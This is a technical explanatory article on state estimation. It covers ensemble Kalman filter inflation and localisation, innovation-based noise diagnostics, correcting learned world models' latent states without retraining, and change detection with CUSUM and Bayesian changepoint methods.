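*A Review of Innovation-Based Methods to Jointly Estimate Model and Observation Error* (Tandeo, Ailliot and colleagues, 2018) explains that an analysis variance that is too small makes the forecast variance too small, which lowers the next analysis variance further, and the filter diverges. Raanes and colleagues reject the stronger claim that the spread shrinks to zero. A narrower ensemble also has a lower gain, so each update narrows it less and the shortfall levels off. The filter can still fail, because in a chaotic system an ensemble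 that starts out too narrow also tends to widen too little during the forecast, and the updates may not make up for it.

### Inflation and localisation

For multiplicative inflation, forecasters multiply the forecast covariance by a factor slightly above 1:

$$P \leftarrow \lambda P, \qquad \lambda > 1$$

In practice, ensemble filters inflate the variance by a factor of $\lambda$ by multiplying each member's distance from the ensemble average by $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1.21$, members at 18, 20 and 22 °C move to 17.8, 20 and 22.2 °C, and the variance rises from 4 to 4.84. For the pallet, inflating at every step has much the same effect as process noise. The gain settles at $1 - 1/\lambda$, so $\lambda = 1.37$ gives 0.27 again.

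Tandeo and colleagues point out that a single factor for the whole state inflates too much where observations are sparse and too little where they are dense. Where no observation ever reduces the spread, a factor of 1.05 per cycle doubles the variance in about 15 cycles. Additive inflation, $P \leftarrow P + D$, avoids this by adding a fixed amount $D$ to the variances, but it requires many samples of random noise. A third method, relaxation to the prior, restores part of the spread that the update has just removed, so it inflates only where observations have reduced the spread. Tandeo and colleagues consider this method more efficient than the other two.

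For localisation, they multiply each entry of the covariance matrix by a number between 0 and 1 that falls with the distance $d_{ij}$ between the two places:

$$P_{ij} \leftarrow \rho_{ij} P_{ij}, \qquad \rho_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2L^2}\right)$$

With a length scale $L$ of 500 km, a covariance keeps 61 per cent of its value at 500 km, 14 per cent at 1,000 km and almost none at 2,000 km. *An Optimal Experimental Design Framework for Adaptive Inflation and Covariance Localization* (Attia and Constantinescu, 2018) gives this formula alongside the Gaspari–Cohn function, a common alternative that is exactly zero beyond $2L$.

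Localisation allows an ensemble of 50 to a few hundred members to work for hundreds of millions of variables. *What the collapse of the ensemble Kalman filter tells us* (Morzfeld, Hodyss and Snyder, 2015) explains that the atmosphere is much larger than the distance over which its errors are correlated, and that each observation depends on only a few nearby variables. Global forecasting therefore resembles many loosely connected regional problems, each far smaller. Localisation needs a meaningful distance between variables, which a robot's map has but the entries of a learned latent state don't.

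Localisation can also increase the need for inflation. It removes real correlations along with false ones, which can make the update narrow the ensemble too much. Attia and Constantinescu say that practitioners still choose $\lambda$ and $L$ mostly by trial and error.

### What inflation can and cannot prevent

In the most extreme failure, *catastrophic filter divergence*, the estimate grows until the computer can no longer represent it, although the real system stays within its normal range. Gottwald and Majda (2013) showed that this can begin when the update places the ensemble in states that the real system never visits. If the model's equations pull the ensemble strongly back from there, the numerical forecast can become unstable. According to *Nonlinear stability and ergodicity of ensemble based Kalman filters* (2015), numerical evidence suggests that this failure happens only when observations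 are sparse.

Tong, Majda and Kelly (2015), in *Nonlinear stability of the ensemble Kalman filter with adaptive covariance inflation*, proposed a remedy that stays off while the filter works well. It monitors $\Theta$, the typical size of the members' innovations, and $\Xi$, the size of the covariance between observed and unobserved quantities. If either exceeds a threshold, the filter adds a variance of $c\,\Theta(1+\Xi)$ to every quantity, where $c$ is a constant, so the inflation grows with the mismatch. They proved that the ensemble then stays bounded for any system that dissipates energy. They also ran 100 trials for each version of the filter on a strongly turbulent test model:

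| Inflation | Trials that blew up | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | – |
| Constant (0.1) | 18 | – |
| Adaptive | 0 | 24.5 |
| Constant and adaptive | 0 | 11.9 |

A naive estimate, which is based on the system's long-run statistics and needs no running model, had an error of 12.9. Adaptive inflation alone prevented every blow-up, but its error was nearly twice as large. Combining it with a constant inflation of only 0.02 gave the best results, reducing the error to 8.5. With that constant inflation alone, 42 of 100 trials blew up.

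Whether a filter is also accurate depends on what the sensors cover. Sanz-Alonso and Waniorek (2024) proved in *Long-Time Accuracy of Ensemble Kalman Filters for Chaotic and Machine-Learned Dynamical Systems* that, with enough inflation, the expected error eventually falls to a fixed multiple of the observation noise. The main condition is that the dynamics shrink errors in the unobserved part of the state. Some chaotic systems meet this condition with few sensors. In the three-variable Lorenz model, a classic test case, observing one variable is enough. The condition fails for a pallet in an aisle that no camera covers, because an error in its estimated position never shrinks by itself.

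The same paper extends the theorem to learned models. If a learned model's prediction for the unobserved part is off by at most $\delta$ after one step, and the observation noise has size $\varepsilon$, the error eventually stays below a constant times $\varepsilon + \delta$. The model only has to be accurate from one observation to the next, so it can work here even if it is useless for long forecasts.

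Theorists have disagreed about how much localisation matters. *A Unified Framework for the Analysis of Accuracy and Stability* (Biswas and Branicki, 2024) proves accuracy for the equations of two-dimensional fluid flow only with inflation, localisation and sufficiently detailed observations together. Sanz-Alonso and Waniorek need no localisation, but their theorem requires at least six ensemble members for every observed dimension, far more than a weather centre has with millions of observations and an ensemble of 50.

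Inflation also fails when the ensemble has too few members to represent all the ways errors can persist or grow. Raanes and colleagues call it "futile" if the ensemble has no more members than the dynamics have non-decaying directions and the filter uses no localisation. In a standard 40-variable test model, 14 members are too few by this rule. Multiplying the spread enlarges existing differences between members but can't create new ones. If every member has the pallet in the same place, the variance of its position is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any factor. Inflation does harm in a linear system with a correct model, enough members and no random noise in the updates, because the sampling errors fade without it.

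### Checking the settings against the innovations

The readings themselves show whether the settings are plausible. An innovation is a forecast error plus a sensor error. If the two are independent and average zero, its variance is $P + R$, so the *normalised innovation squared*,

$$\frac{(y - \bar s)^2}{P + R},$$

should average 1. A higher average means that the forecasts miss by more than the settings allow, and a lower one that the settings are too cautious.

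For the pallet, the first innovation after the nudge is 10 cm and its predicted variance is 1.01, which gives a score of 99. That reading moves the estimate by only 0.1 cm. Fifty readings later, the score is still 44. The mismatch is obvious from the score long before the estimate catches up, but a plain Kalman filter doesn't use the score.

Even with correct settings and Gaussian errors, about one in twenty scores exceeds 4 by chance. The average of $n$ independent scores has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 0.01 for 20,000 observations but 0.45 for ten. With that many observations, a weather centre can check its settings at every cycle, while a robot with one distance sensor has to average over time, as sequential drift tests also do.

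The same quantity can set the inflation. Tandeo and colleagues give the estimate which, for one directly measured quantity, is

$$\lambda = \frac{(y-\bar s)^2 - R}{P}.$$

After the nudge this comes to (100 − 1)/0.01 = 9,900. The inflated variance is 99, the gain is 0.99, and the estimate jumps to 9.9 cm in a single step. But a single faulty reading of 10 cm would move it just as far, and an ordinary innovation of 0.5 cm gives a meaningless factor of −75. Operational systems therefore blend each new value with earlier ones, which slows their response. *Data assimilation for estimating time-varying reproduction numbers*, which tracks how fast an epidemic spreads, describes a more refined version by Jeffrey Anderson that treats the inflation factor as uncertain and adjusts it with each innovation.

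A recent filter regulates itself with the consistency ratio. Liang, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance-Informed Ensemble Score Filtering*, borrow from the diffusion models that generate images: their filter transforms random noise into updated ensemble members, with no neural network to train. At every cycle it adds up the squared innovations of all the observations and divides by the total predicted variance:

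$$\rho = \frac{\sum_j d_j^2}{\sum_j \left[(1 + 1/N)\,s_j^2 + r_j\right]}$$

Here $d_j$ is an innovation, $s_j^2$ the ensemble's variance for that observation, $r_j$ the sensor's variance and $N$ the number of members. The term $1/N$ accounts for the error in the average of a finite ensemble. The filter smooths the ratio, giving the newest value a weight of 0.3, and multiplies the parameter that controls the ensemble's spread by the square root of the result. It also keeps the parameter within fixed limits. In one experiment these were 0.05 and 0.15, so even a ratio of 99 could at most have tripled the parameter.

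That experiment used a 40-variable chaotic model in which the sensors measured half the variables and flattened large values. The new filter stayed stable in all 40 runs, and a standard localised ensemble filter stayed stable in 29. In the stable runs, the average error was 0.40 for the new filter and 0.53 for the standard one. With simple linear sensors, the standard filter had the lower error, 0.076 against 0.115. The two filters differ in their whole update method, so the comparison doesn't show how much the self-calibration contributed.

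### Why one ratio cannot tell model noise from sensor noise

The gain depends only on the ratio of model noise to sensor noise, but the computed uncertainty depends on the size of both. Tandeo and colleagues show this by simulating a quantity whose model and sensor noise both have a variance of 1. With the correct settings, their 95 per cent intervals contained the truth 95 per cent of the time. When they set both variances to 0.1, the estimates were identical, but the intervals contained the truth only 36 per cent of the time. With both set to 10, the intervals contained it 100 per cent of the time. The consistency ratio would reveal both mistakes, because the predicted variance is ten times too small or too large.

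The ratio doesn't reveal which of the two variances is wrong. Suppose a robot tracks a trolley that people keep pushing back and forth, and its filter assumes $Q = 0.5$ and $R = 1$. The forecast variance settles at 1, the gain at 0.5 and the predicted innovation variance at 2. In operation the squared innovations average 4, so the ratio is 2. At least two different situations produce exactly this result:

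| True noise variances | Average squared innovation | Average product of successive innovations | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2, sensor 1 | 4 | +1 | 0.73 |
| Model 0, sensor 3 | 4 | −1 | falls towards 0 |

The robot should rely more on its sensor if people push the trolley around more than the engineer assumed, and less if the sensor is noisier than assumed. An engineer who responds to every high ratio with more inflation will make the robot rely more on the sensor even when the sensor is noisier than assumed. In Liang and colleagues' filter, a large innovation widens the forecast spread and can also raise the sensor variance, which has the opposite effect on how much the filter relies on the sensor. It raises the variance mainly to keep the calculation stable while the filter settles in.

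The order of the innovations contains the missing information. When the gain is too low, the estimate lags behind the trolley, and successive innovations tend to have the same sign. When the gain is too high, the estimate follows the sensor's noise, and the next innovation tends to have the opposite sign. In 1970, Raman Mehra used the products of successive innovations to estimate both noise variances. His method assumes that errors average zero and are independent from one step to the next. In larger systems, it can recover only some of the entries of $Q$.

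Weather centres more often use a diagnostic that Gérald Desroziers and colleagues published in 2005. It multiplies each innovation by the residual, the difference between observation and analysis. If the settings are right, this product equals $R$ on average. This doesn't help with the trolley. The gain is 0.5, so the residual is always half the innovation and the product averages 2 in both situations. The diagnostic would estimate both the forecast variance and the sensor variance as 2, which is wrong in both situations.

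When forecasters have many observations at once, they can also use spatial patterns in the innovations (the differences between observations and forecasts). Tandeo and colleagues describe a method from 1986 that assumes instruments err independently, so it attributes any correlation between innovations at different places to errors in the forecast. Dense satellite data often violate that assumption.

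All these methods estimate how large random errors usually are. They can't identify the cause of a sudden shift, because a knocked sensor that read 10 cm too far would have produced the same score of 99 and the same run of positive signs as the nudged pallet.

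## Correcting the state of a learned world model without retraining it

A Kalman update requires a variance for the forecast, a variance for the sensor and a way to predict the sensor's reading. A learned world model usually has none of these. Its state is an unlabelled latent vector, and its weights normally stay fixed after training. New observations can still correct the latent vector, and in several recent experiments this compensated for large errors in the model's dynamics.

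### A recurrent network as a filter

Dreamer agents correct their latent state at every step, with the prior as the forecast and the posterior as the analysis. Training links the two through the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a single number with bell-shaped distributions, where the prior has mean $\bar s$ and variance $P$ and the posterior has mean $\hat s$ and variance $\hat P$, it is

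$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac12\left[\ln\frac{P}{\hat P} + \frac{\hat P + (\hat s - \bar s)^2}{P} - 1\right].$$

In the thermometer example, a reading of 23.0 °C changed the forecast of 20.0 °C with variance 4 into an analysis of 22.4 °C with variance 0.8. The divergence between the two is 1.12. A reading of 20.0 °C would have given 0.40, and a reading of 40 °C would have given 32.4. The divergence is larger when an observation changes the estimate more.

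The network is trained to reconstruct each image from the posterior while keeping this divergence low. The prior therefore has to predict the posterior well, and the posterior has to contain information from the image but depart from the prior only where that helps the reconstruction. DreamerV2 puts four times as much weight on improving the prior as on restraining the posterior, so training lowers the divergence mostly by making the forecast more accurate.

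A recurrent network can also learn to infer things that no single image shows, much as the Kalman filter inferred the trolley's velocity. *FlowMo-WM* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict how simulated boats move in hidden currents, using only overhead images and past commands. One recurrent network summarises the last 8 steps, mainly to capture the boat's momentum, and another summarises the last 32 to capture slower influences such as the current. With both summaries, the average position error after 60 predicted steps was 0.344. The error rose to 0.840 when the researchers set the longer summary to zero, and to 1.100 when they replaced it with the summary from a different episode. Using an inferred current that no longer applies can therefore be worse than using none. The current never changed during an episode, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the model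 would adjust to a new one.

A learned filter of this kind has no gain for an engineer to adjust, for example when the camera lens gets dirty. It also lacks a calibrated error estimate, because training fits the prior's spread to the posterior rather than to measured errors in metres or degrees. Unlike the normalised innovation squared, which should average 1, the KL divergence has no target value, because it also depends on how much new information the images usually contain. An engineer can only compare it with values recorded while the model was working well.

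The learned correction can also be weak in unfamiliar conditions. An, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy*, trained a recurrent model like PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, on 50 demonstrations for each of three robot tasks. Under conditions that differed from the demonstrations, using the posterior instead of the prior lowered the model's prediction error by only 3 to 8 per cent. A Kalman filter with an estimated gain, applied to a separately trained predictor, lowered that predictor's error by 25 to 45 per cent. Fifty demonstrations are few for a recurrent model, and the comparison served to test a rival method, so it is weak evidence about a Dreamer agent with ample training data.

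### Controlling a chaotic flow with three sensors

One way to give a recurrent network an explicit gain is to run an ensemble Kalman filter on its internal state. Ozan, Nóvoa and colleagues (2025), in *Data-assimilated model-informed reinforcement learning*, did this for an agent that has to calm a chaotic flow. The flow obeys the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard test case for chaos that also describes flame fronts and thin liquid films:

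$$u_t = f - u_{xx} - u_{xxxx} - u\,u_x$$

Here $u$ is the velocity at position $x$ on a ring, and each subscript marks a derivative with respect to time or position. The $u_{xx}$ term amplifies ripples, the $u_{xxxx}$ term damps the short ones, and the $u\,u_x$ term transfers energy between long and short ripples. The agent controls $f$, the push from eight actuators around the ring. Its reward is higher when the flow is calmer and the actuators do less work.

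In the main experiment, small differences between two flows grow on average by a factor of 2.7 in about 500 time steps. A motionless flow also satisfies the equation but is unstable. With the ring length used here, the fastest-growing ripple increases by about 11 per cent every ten steps, so the agent has to keep counteracting ripples even after it has calmed the flow.

The simulation represents the flow by its velocity at 64 points. Ozan and colleagues used an *echo state network* as the world model. This is a recurrent network with fixed random connections in which only the output layer is trained. Its internal state, called the reservoir, has 1,000 numbers. Training is a linear regression and took about five seconds. The training data included the velocity at all 64 points from 40 simulated runs with random actuator commands. In test runs, the network's predictions had an average error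 of about 3 per cent over 500 steps.

The agent then works in a loop:

1. It runs 50 copies of the reservoir forward from slightly different states, all with the same actuator commands.
2. Every ten steps it takes a reading from each sensor. The noise in these readings has a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the largest true reading at that moment.
3. It uses the output layer to compute what the sensors should read according to each copy. The ensemble Kalman filter then corrects all 1,000 numbers in each copy through their covariances with the predicted readings, just as a thermometer in town A corrected the temperature in town B.
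4. It widens the spread of the copies by 2 per cent, to keep the filter from becoming overconfident.
5. It averages the velocities from all copies and passes the result to the policy, which chooses a new command at every step.

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on these estimates. The reward has to come from the estimated flow too, because combining the true reward with an estimated state made training unstable whenever the two didn't match.

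The agent could calm the flow with three sensors. The same learning algorithm without a world model needed at least eight, even with noise-free readings at every step. With 10 per cent noise, the results of the algorithm without a world model got much worse, even with sensors at all 64 points. Ozan, Nóvoa and Magri (2025) had reported the same minimum of eight sensors in a shorter paper, *Data-Assimilated Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Partially Observed Chaotic Flows*.

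The comparison favours the world model in two ways. The echo state network learned from complete velocity fields, which the model-free agent with few sensors never received. The model-free agent also had no memory of earlier readings, although memory is a common remedy for missing sensors. The simulated sensors also had no systematic error, and the filter used the correct noise level, which an engineer would rarely know so exactly.

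The experiment also produced a mismatch between the model and the flow that wasn't added deliberately. The network had learned from randomly driven flows, but a successful policy calms the flow into states that the training data didn't contain. As the policy improved, the network's predictions therefore stayed accurate for fewer steps. The filter compensated without changing the network's weights, because the predictions only had to be accurate enough for the ten steps between readings.

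A cruder physics-based model worked about as well. It used the same equation but represented the flow with 16 waves instead of 64, and three sensors were again enough. Ensemble size mattered more. Increasing the ensemble from 10 to 50 copies improved the average return by about 50 per cent, but increasing it from 50 to 100 improved the return by only about 5 per cent.

Ozan and colleagues also tested flows with lower viscosity, which were harder to control and needed more actuators and more sensor data. For the most chaotic flow, they raised the ensemble to 200 copies and the inflation to 5 per cent. They retrained the echo state network for each viscosity, so the experiments don't show whether the filter alone could have handled a change in the flow's physics.

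### Using past errors to correct the next prediction

An and colleagues developed a correction that needs neither an ensemble nor covariances. Their robot encodes its latest observations as a latent state $z_t$, and a world model $f$ with fixed weights predicts the next one. In simplified notation, the method is

$$\tilde z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t) + g\,c_t, \qquad c_{t+1} = c_t + (z_{t+1} - \tilde z_{t+1}).$$

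Here $\tilde z_{t+1}$ is the corrected prediction and $z_{t+1}$ is the latent state that the robot actually observes next. The term in brackets is the innovation, so $c_t$ is the running total of all innovations so far, starting from zero. The gain $g$ sets how much of this total to add to the next prediction. (The paper writes the rule with an auxiliary "feedback state" and defines $c_t$ as the gap between it and the observed state, which comes to the same thing.)

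Suppose that the model's prediction is always 0.2 too low and the gain is 0.5:

| Step | Running total | Correction | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.025 |

The remaining error halves at each step. The running total approaches 0.4, at which point the correction is 0.2 and cancels the model's error. Control engineers call this integral action and use it to remove steady errors in devices such as thermostats.

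The paper proves a general version. If the model's error per step is never larger than $\delta$ and settles to a constant value, and if $g$ lies between 0 and 2, then in the long run

$$|c_t| \le \frac{\delta}{g}.$$

With $\delta = 0.2$ and $g = 0.5$, the limit is 0.4, as in the table. The bound applies to the running total, while the error of the corrected prediction goes to zero.

This method takes the encoded observation as the present state and corrects only the prediction of what comes next, whereas a Kalman filter estimates the present state by weighing the forecast against the observation. The method therefore works better when the model has a steady bias than when a robot's sensors are noisy.

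In tests on nine tasks in which the robot started from an unfamiliar pose, the correction reduced the mean squared prediction error by 14.5 to 76.4 per cent. The largest reduction came when a real robot had to open a drawer. On four simulated household tasks, the correction reduced the error by 47.8 per cent under different lighting and 42.2 per cent with different backgrounds, but only 6.8 per cent with sensor noise. Lighting and backgrounds may produce a fairly steady error that a running total can remove, whereas sensor noise keeps changing.

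An and colleagues used the corrected predictions to guide a diffusion policy, which generates a sequence of actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. In the last few steps, the world model predicts the outcome of the unfinished actions. The method then adjusts the actions so that the predicted outcome is closer to a state from an expert demonstration. It gives more weight to the parts of the latent state that actions can influence.

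Average success on seven simulated tasks rose from 0.40 for the unguided policy to 0.52. Guidance with the uncorrected world model reached 0.43. Training the world model on additional robot runs brought the result to 0.45, so in this comparison the correction, together with the weighting, helped more than extra data did. Results on three of the tasks separate the contributions:

| Method | Average success on three tasks |
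|---|---|
| Unguided policy | 0.32 |
| Guidance, uncorrected model | 0.36 |
| Guidance, corrected model | 0.42 |
| Guidance, corrected model and weighting | 0.47 |

The correction itself accounts for about 6 of the 15 percentage points gained. When the real robot started from unfamiliar poses, its success rate rose from 40 to 80 per cent for picking up a peach and from 20 to 70 per cent for the drawer task, with 20 trials per result.

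The correction takes about 15 milliseconds of the roughly one second the robot needs to plan 15 actions. It also works on a much larger pretrained model, Fast-WAM-Joint. For that model, the researchers replaced the running total with a moving average of recent errors and added half of that average to each prediction. This version can remove only half of a constant error, but old errors gradually stop affecting it. It reduced the prediction error from unfamiliar starting poses by 18.3 per cent, and the success rate rose from 77.1 to 81.4 per cent.

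### When the model's error keeps changing

The proof assumes that the model's error settles to a constant, but a robot's error often depends on what it does. The robot with the weak motor, for example, covers 1.7 metres when commanded to drive 2.0. After many forward drives, the correction subtracts 0.3 metres from each prediction. If the robot is then commanded to reverse 2.0 metres, the model predicts −2.0, the correction changes this to −2.3, and the robot moves −1.7. The corrected prediction is off by 0.6 metres, twice the error of the uncorrected model.

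If the robot keeps reversing, the error halves at each step as before. If it alternates between driving forwards and backwards, the error settles at 0.4 metres, which is worse than the 0.3 metres without any correction. The general rule is that the remaining error $p_t$ depends on how much the model's error $d_t$ has changed since the last step:

$$p_{t+1} = (1-g)\,p_t + (d_{t+1} - d_t)$$

If the model's error grows by 0.1 at every step, a correction with a gain of 0.5 leaves a constant error of 0.2. If the errors are random and independent from one step to the next, correcting with a gain of $g$ multiplies the mean squared error by $2/(2-g)$, which is an increase of a third when the gain is 0.5. A smaller gain limits this harm but takes longer to remove a steady error.

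An and colleagues found that in the last third of an episode, the size of the error typically still varied by 11 to 21 per cent of its average. The assumption in the proof therefore doesn't hold exactly, but enough of the error was steady for the correction to help. On four tasks, gains between 0.015 and 0.375 per step all reduced the prediction error, by 7.6 to 24.9 per cent. A gain of 0.75 increased it by 8.6 to 20 per cent, even though the proof allows any gain below 2. An engineer therefore has to choose the gain from recorded data, and a value that worked on that data may be too high if the model's errors later become more erratic.

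### Why a Kalman update may fail in a latent space

A Kalman update moves an estimate along a straight line towards the observation, but the valid states in a latent space may lie on a curve. Suppose a network represents the angle of a rotating joint as a point on a circle of radius 1. The forecast is 0 degrees, at (1, 0), and the observation is 90 degrees, at (0, 1). With a gain of 0.5, the update gives (0.5, 0.5). This point is only 0.71 from the centre, so it doesn't correspond to any joint angle, and if the network has learned only from points on the circle, its next prediction could be almost anything. The problem is even clearer in the second Dreamer, whose latent state consists of 32 choices among 32 categories each, because a weighted average of category 3 and category 7 isn't a category.

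In *Latent Auto-Encoder Ensemble Kalman Filter for Nonlinear Data Assimilation*, Tong, Wang and Yan (2026) argue that the problem is a mismatch between the Kalman update and the space in which it is applied. The Kalman formulas are exact for linear dynamics and Gaussian errors. Inflation and localisation reduce the errors caused by a small ensemble, but they don't make nonlinear dynamics linear. The researchers therefore train a latent space in which the dynamics are linear.

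An encoder $E$ turns the physical state $x_t$ into a latent vector, a decoder $D$ turns it back, and a single matrix $A$ advances it by one step. The three learn together by minimising

$$\|D(E(x_t)) - x_t\|^2 + \|D(A\,E(x_t)) - x_{t+1}\|^2 + \|A\,E(x_t) - E(x_{t+1})\|^2.$$

The first term makes the latent vector retain the whole state. The second makes the decoded prediction match the next physical state, and the third makes the predicted latent vector match the next state's latent vector. A further penalty applies if $A$ can lengthen any vector, because repeated predictions could then grow without limit. For the rotating joint, $A$ could be a rotation. The point (0.5, 0.5) would then do little harm, since it would keep turning at the right speed.

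In a second stage, another encoder learns to map a short series of sensor readings to the latent vector of the true state. Forecasts and observations are then in the same latent space, so the ordinary ensemble Kalman filter can combine them.

Tong and colleagues tested the method on the 40-variable Lorenz-96 model, with noisy readings of every second variable. When readings arrived every 0.1 time units, the method had a relative error of 0.15. A similar network with unconstrained, nonlinear latent dynamics had an error of 0.83, and a standard ensemble filter with localisation, which used the system's actual equations, had an error of 0.16. When readings arrived half as often, the errors were 0.19 for the method, 1.20 for the nonlinear network and 0.17 for the ensemble filter. The method, which uses a linear latent space, was about as accurate as the filter with the correct equations, and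 it needed no localisation, which is hard to apply to latent vectors.

Linear dynamics also have drawbacks, however. In these results, the network had to expand 40 physical variables into a latent vector with 64 entries. If $A$ never lengthens a vector, two latent states can never move apart, but nearby states of a chaotic system do. The method can still work when each forecast covers only a short interval, but it is less suited to planning far ahead. The published algorithm also adds no process noise to its forecasts, so over a long run the gain would probably shrink as it did for the stationary pallet, unless an engineer added noise or inflation. The tests involved no actions, and training required complete physical states.

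*LD-EnFF* (Tian, Shen and colleagues, 2026) took the opposite approach, keeping the nonlinear latent dynamics and replacing the Kalman update. Its filter gradually moves random samples until they represent the forecast, and steers them towards states that fit the new observation. The samples can follow curved paths, so the corrected states don't have to be weighted averages.

Tian and colleagues also changed how the filter relates observations to the latent state. With only a few sensors, many different states can produce the same readings, so a network that converts readings directly into a state has no single right answer to learn. They instead train a network, called a learned observation operator, to predict the readings from the latent state. Their filter can also correct an unknown constant of the system, such as a fluid's Reynolds number, along with the state. In simulations of turbulent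 flow, tsunamis and the atmosphere, it had the lowest average final error of the methods they compared.

The echo state network of Ozan and colleagues also has nonlinear dynamics, but an ordinary Kalman update worked on it. One likely reason is that its output layer is linear, so the predicted readings change in proportion to the reservoir's state. Frequent readings also keep each correction small, and the dynamics are nearly linear over small changes.

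### High reward from an inaccurate model

Frequent correction can hide a poor world model, because an agent that receives a new image at every step may never need accurate predictions many steps ahead. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested whether successful agents have models that follow the real dynamics. They call a model *faithful* if it meets two conditions. First, encoding a state and then predicting the next latent state must give the same result as letting the real system take the step and then encoding the outcome:

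$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))$$

Here $f$ is the real dynamics, $\hat f$ is the learned dynamics, and $r$ converts a real state to a latent one. Second, different real states must have different latent states, so that no information is lost. Without this condition, a model that assigned the same latent vector to every state would pass, because its predictions would always be right.

To test the first condition, the researchers ran each model forward without new observations and compared its predictions with the latent states it computed from the real observations. They call the resulting score *latent rollout consistency*. A faithful model scores 100 per cent, however long the rollout. To test the second condition, they trained small networks to recover physical quantities such as position and velocity from the latent state.

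DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM were tested on three simple simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with a two-joint arm. None of the models solved a task by modelling its dynamics faithfully. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their predictions became inaccurate after only a few steps. For the pole on a cart, predictions based on images departed from the actual motion within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. After training, LeWM chooses its actions by planning with its predictions, so it needed accurate ones to succeed. It scored poorly on the cart task when working from images.

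The small networks recovered velocities less accurately than positions. Relative to a baseline with shuffled targets, their errors were 3 to 22 per cent for velocities and mostly 0 to 7 per cent for positions. A single image shows where a pole is but not how fast it is moving. Supplying the true velocities made the predictions of TD-MPC2 and LeWM much more accurate but didn't help DreamerV3. The researchers suggest this may be because in DreamerV3 only the posterior received the velocities, while the prior had to predict without them.

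Missing velocities were only part of the explanation. In another test, LeWM received the complete physical state, scrambled in a way that a suitable network could undo exactly. It still solved the cart task with one layer of scrambling but failed with two. The model could therefore fail to learn how the state changes even when its input contained all the information about the state.

The researchers present these results as counterexamples on simple tasks, not as proof that all latent world models behave this way. The test runs also used random actions, so some of the low scores may come from states that a trained agent rarely visits. The risk is greatest when observations stop. If a robot has relied on a new image at every step and something blocks its camera, it has only its prior to go on, and its past high rewards don't show that the prior is accurate.

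## Detecting that the model and the world have drifted apart

A robot with a weak motor or a knocked camera needs to do more than correct its state estimate again, but first it has to detect that something has changed. After each innovation, the difference between an actual and a predicted sensor reading, it must either raise an alarm or keep watching. It can go wrong by raising an alarm when nothing has changed, or by taking too long to raise one after a real change.

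*Detection delay* is the number of readings between the change and the alarm. The usual measure of false alarms is the *average run length*, the average number of readings before an alarm if nothing ever changes. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) defines the *false-alarm rate* as one divided by this number. A more sensitive test has a shorter delay but raises more false alarms. In one of the paper's examples, the average of a noisy signal rises by a tenth of its standard deviation at reading 500. With a threshold of 2, the test raises its alarm 60 readings after the change, but when the threshold is lowered to 1, it raises a false alarm at reading 112.

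### The CUSUM test

Most tests begin by standardising the prediction error, which means subtracting its normal average and dividing by its normal standard deviation, so a standardised error of 3 is three standard deviations above the normal average. The simplest test raises an alarm when a single standardised error exceeds a threshold. It ignores all earlier readings, so it often misses small, lasting changes.

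In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding the errors up. The *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, keeps a running score:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

Here $z_t$ is the standardised error, and the test raises an alarm when the score $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Subtracting the slack $k$ at every reading keeps the score near zero while errors are normal. Suppose $k = 0.5$ and $h = 8$, and the standardised error jumps from 0 to 3 and stays there. The score goes to 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10, so the alarm comes at the fourth reading. If the error jumps only to 1, the score grows by 0.5 per reading and passes 8 at the seventeenth.

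Real readings also contain noise. If the errors are independent and bell-shaped, these settings give an average run length of about 19,000 readings. A single-reading test needs a threshold of about 3.9 to match that, and it is far slower for small jumps:

| Jump (standard deviations) | Average delay, single-reading test | Average delay, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,800 | 84 |
| 1 | 500 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |

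At ten readings a second, a false alarm every 19,000 readings means one every 32 minutes, so a robot would raise about 15 in an eight-hour shift. Raising $h$ to 10.7 would reduce this to about one per shift and delay detection of a jump of 1 by only five more readings.

False alarms are cheap to reduce because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the average run length $A$. Xie and colleagues give the shortest possible delay, when false alarms are rare, as approximately

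$$\frac{\ln A}{D},$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between the distributions of errors after and before the change. For a jump of $\delta$ standard deviations, $D = \delta^2/2$, so a jump half as large takes four times as long to detect. CUSUM reaches this limit if the errors are independent and the engineer knows both distributions. In practice the size of the jump is unknown. The best slack is half the jump that the engineer wants to catch, so 0.5 suits a jump of 1.

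### Bayesian online changepoint detection

CUSUM gives an alarm but no probability that a change has happened. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate one by tracking the *run length*, the number of readings since the last change. Their method keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates it with each reading:

1. It calculates how probable the new reading is under each run length, using only the data from that run.
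2. It allows each run either to continue or to end in a change. The *hazard* $H$ is the assumed probability of a change at each step.
3. It rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose errors have averaged 0 for a long time, with a variance of 1, and that after a change their average could be anything, with a typical size of 3. If the next reading is 3, it is about 18 times more probable if a change has just happened than if it hasn't. But with a hazard (the chance of a change at each step) of 1 in 100, the odds were 99 to 1 against a change, so the probability of one rises only to 15 per cent. A second reading of 3 raises it to 92 per cent and a third to 99.9 per cent. With a hazard of 1 in 1,000, the probabilities after one, two and three such readings are 2, 54 and 99 per cent.

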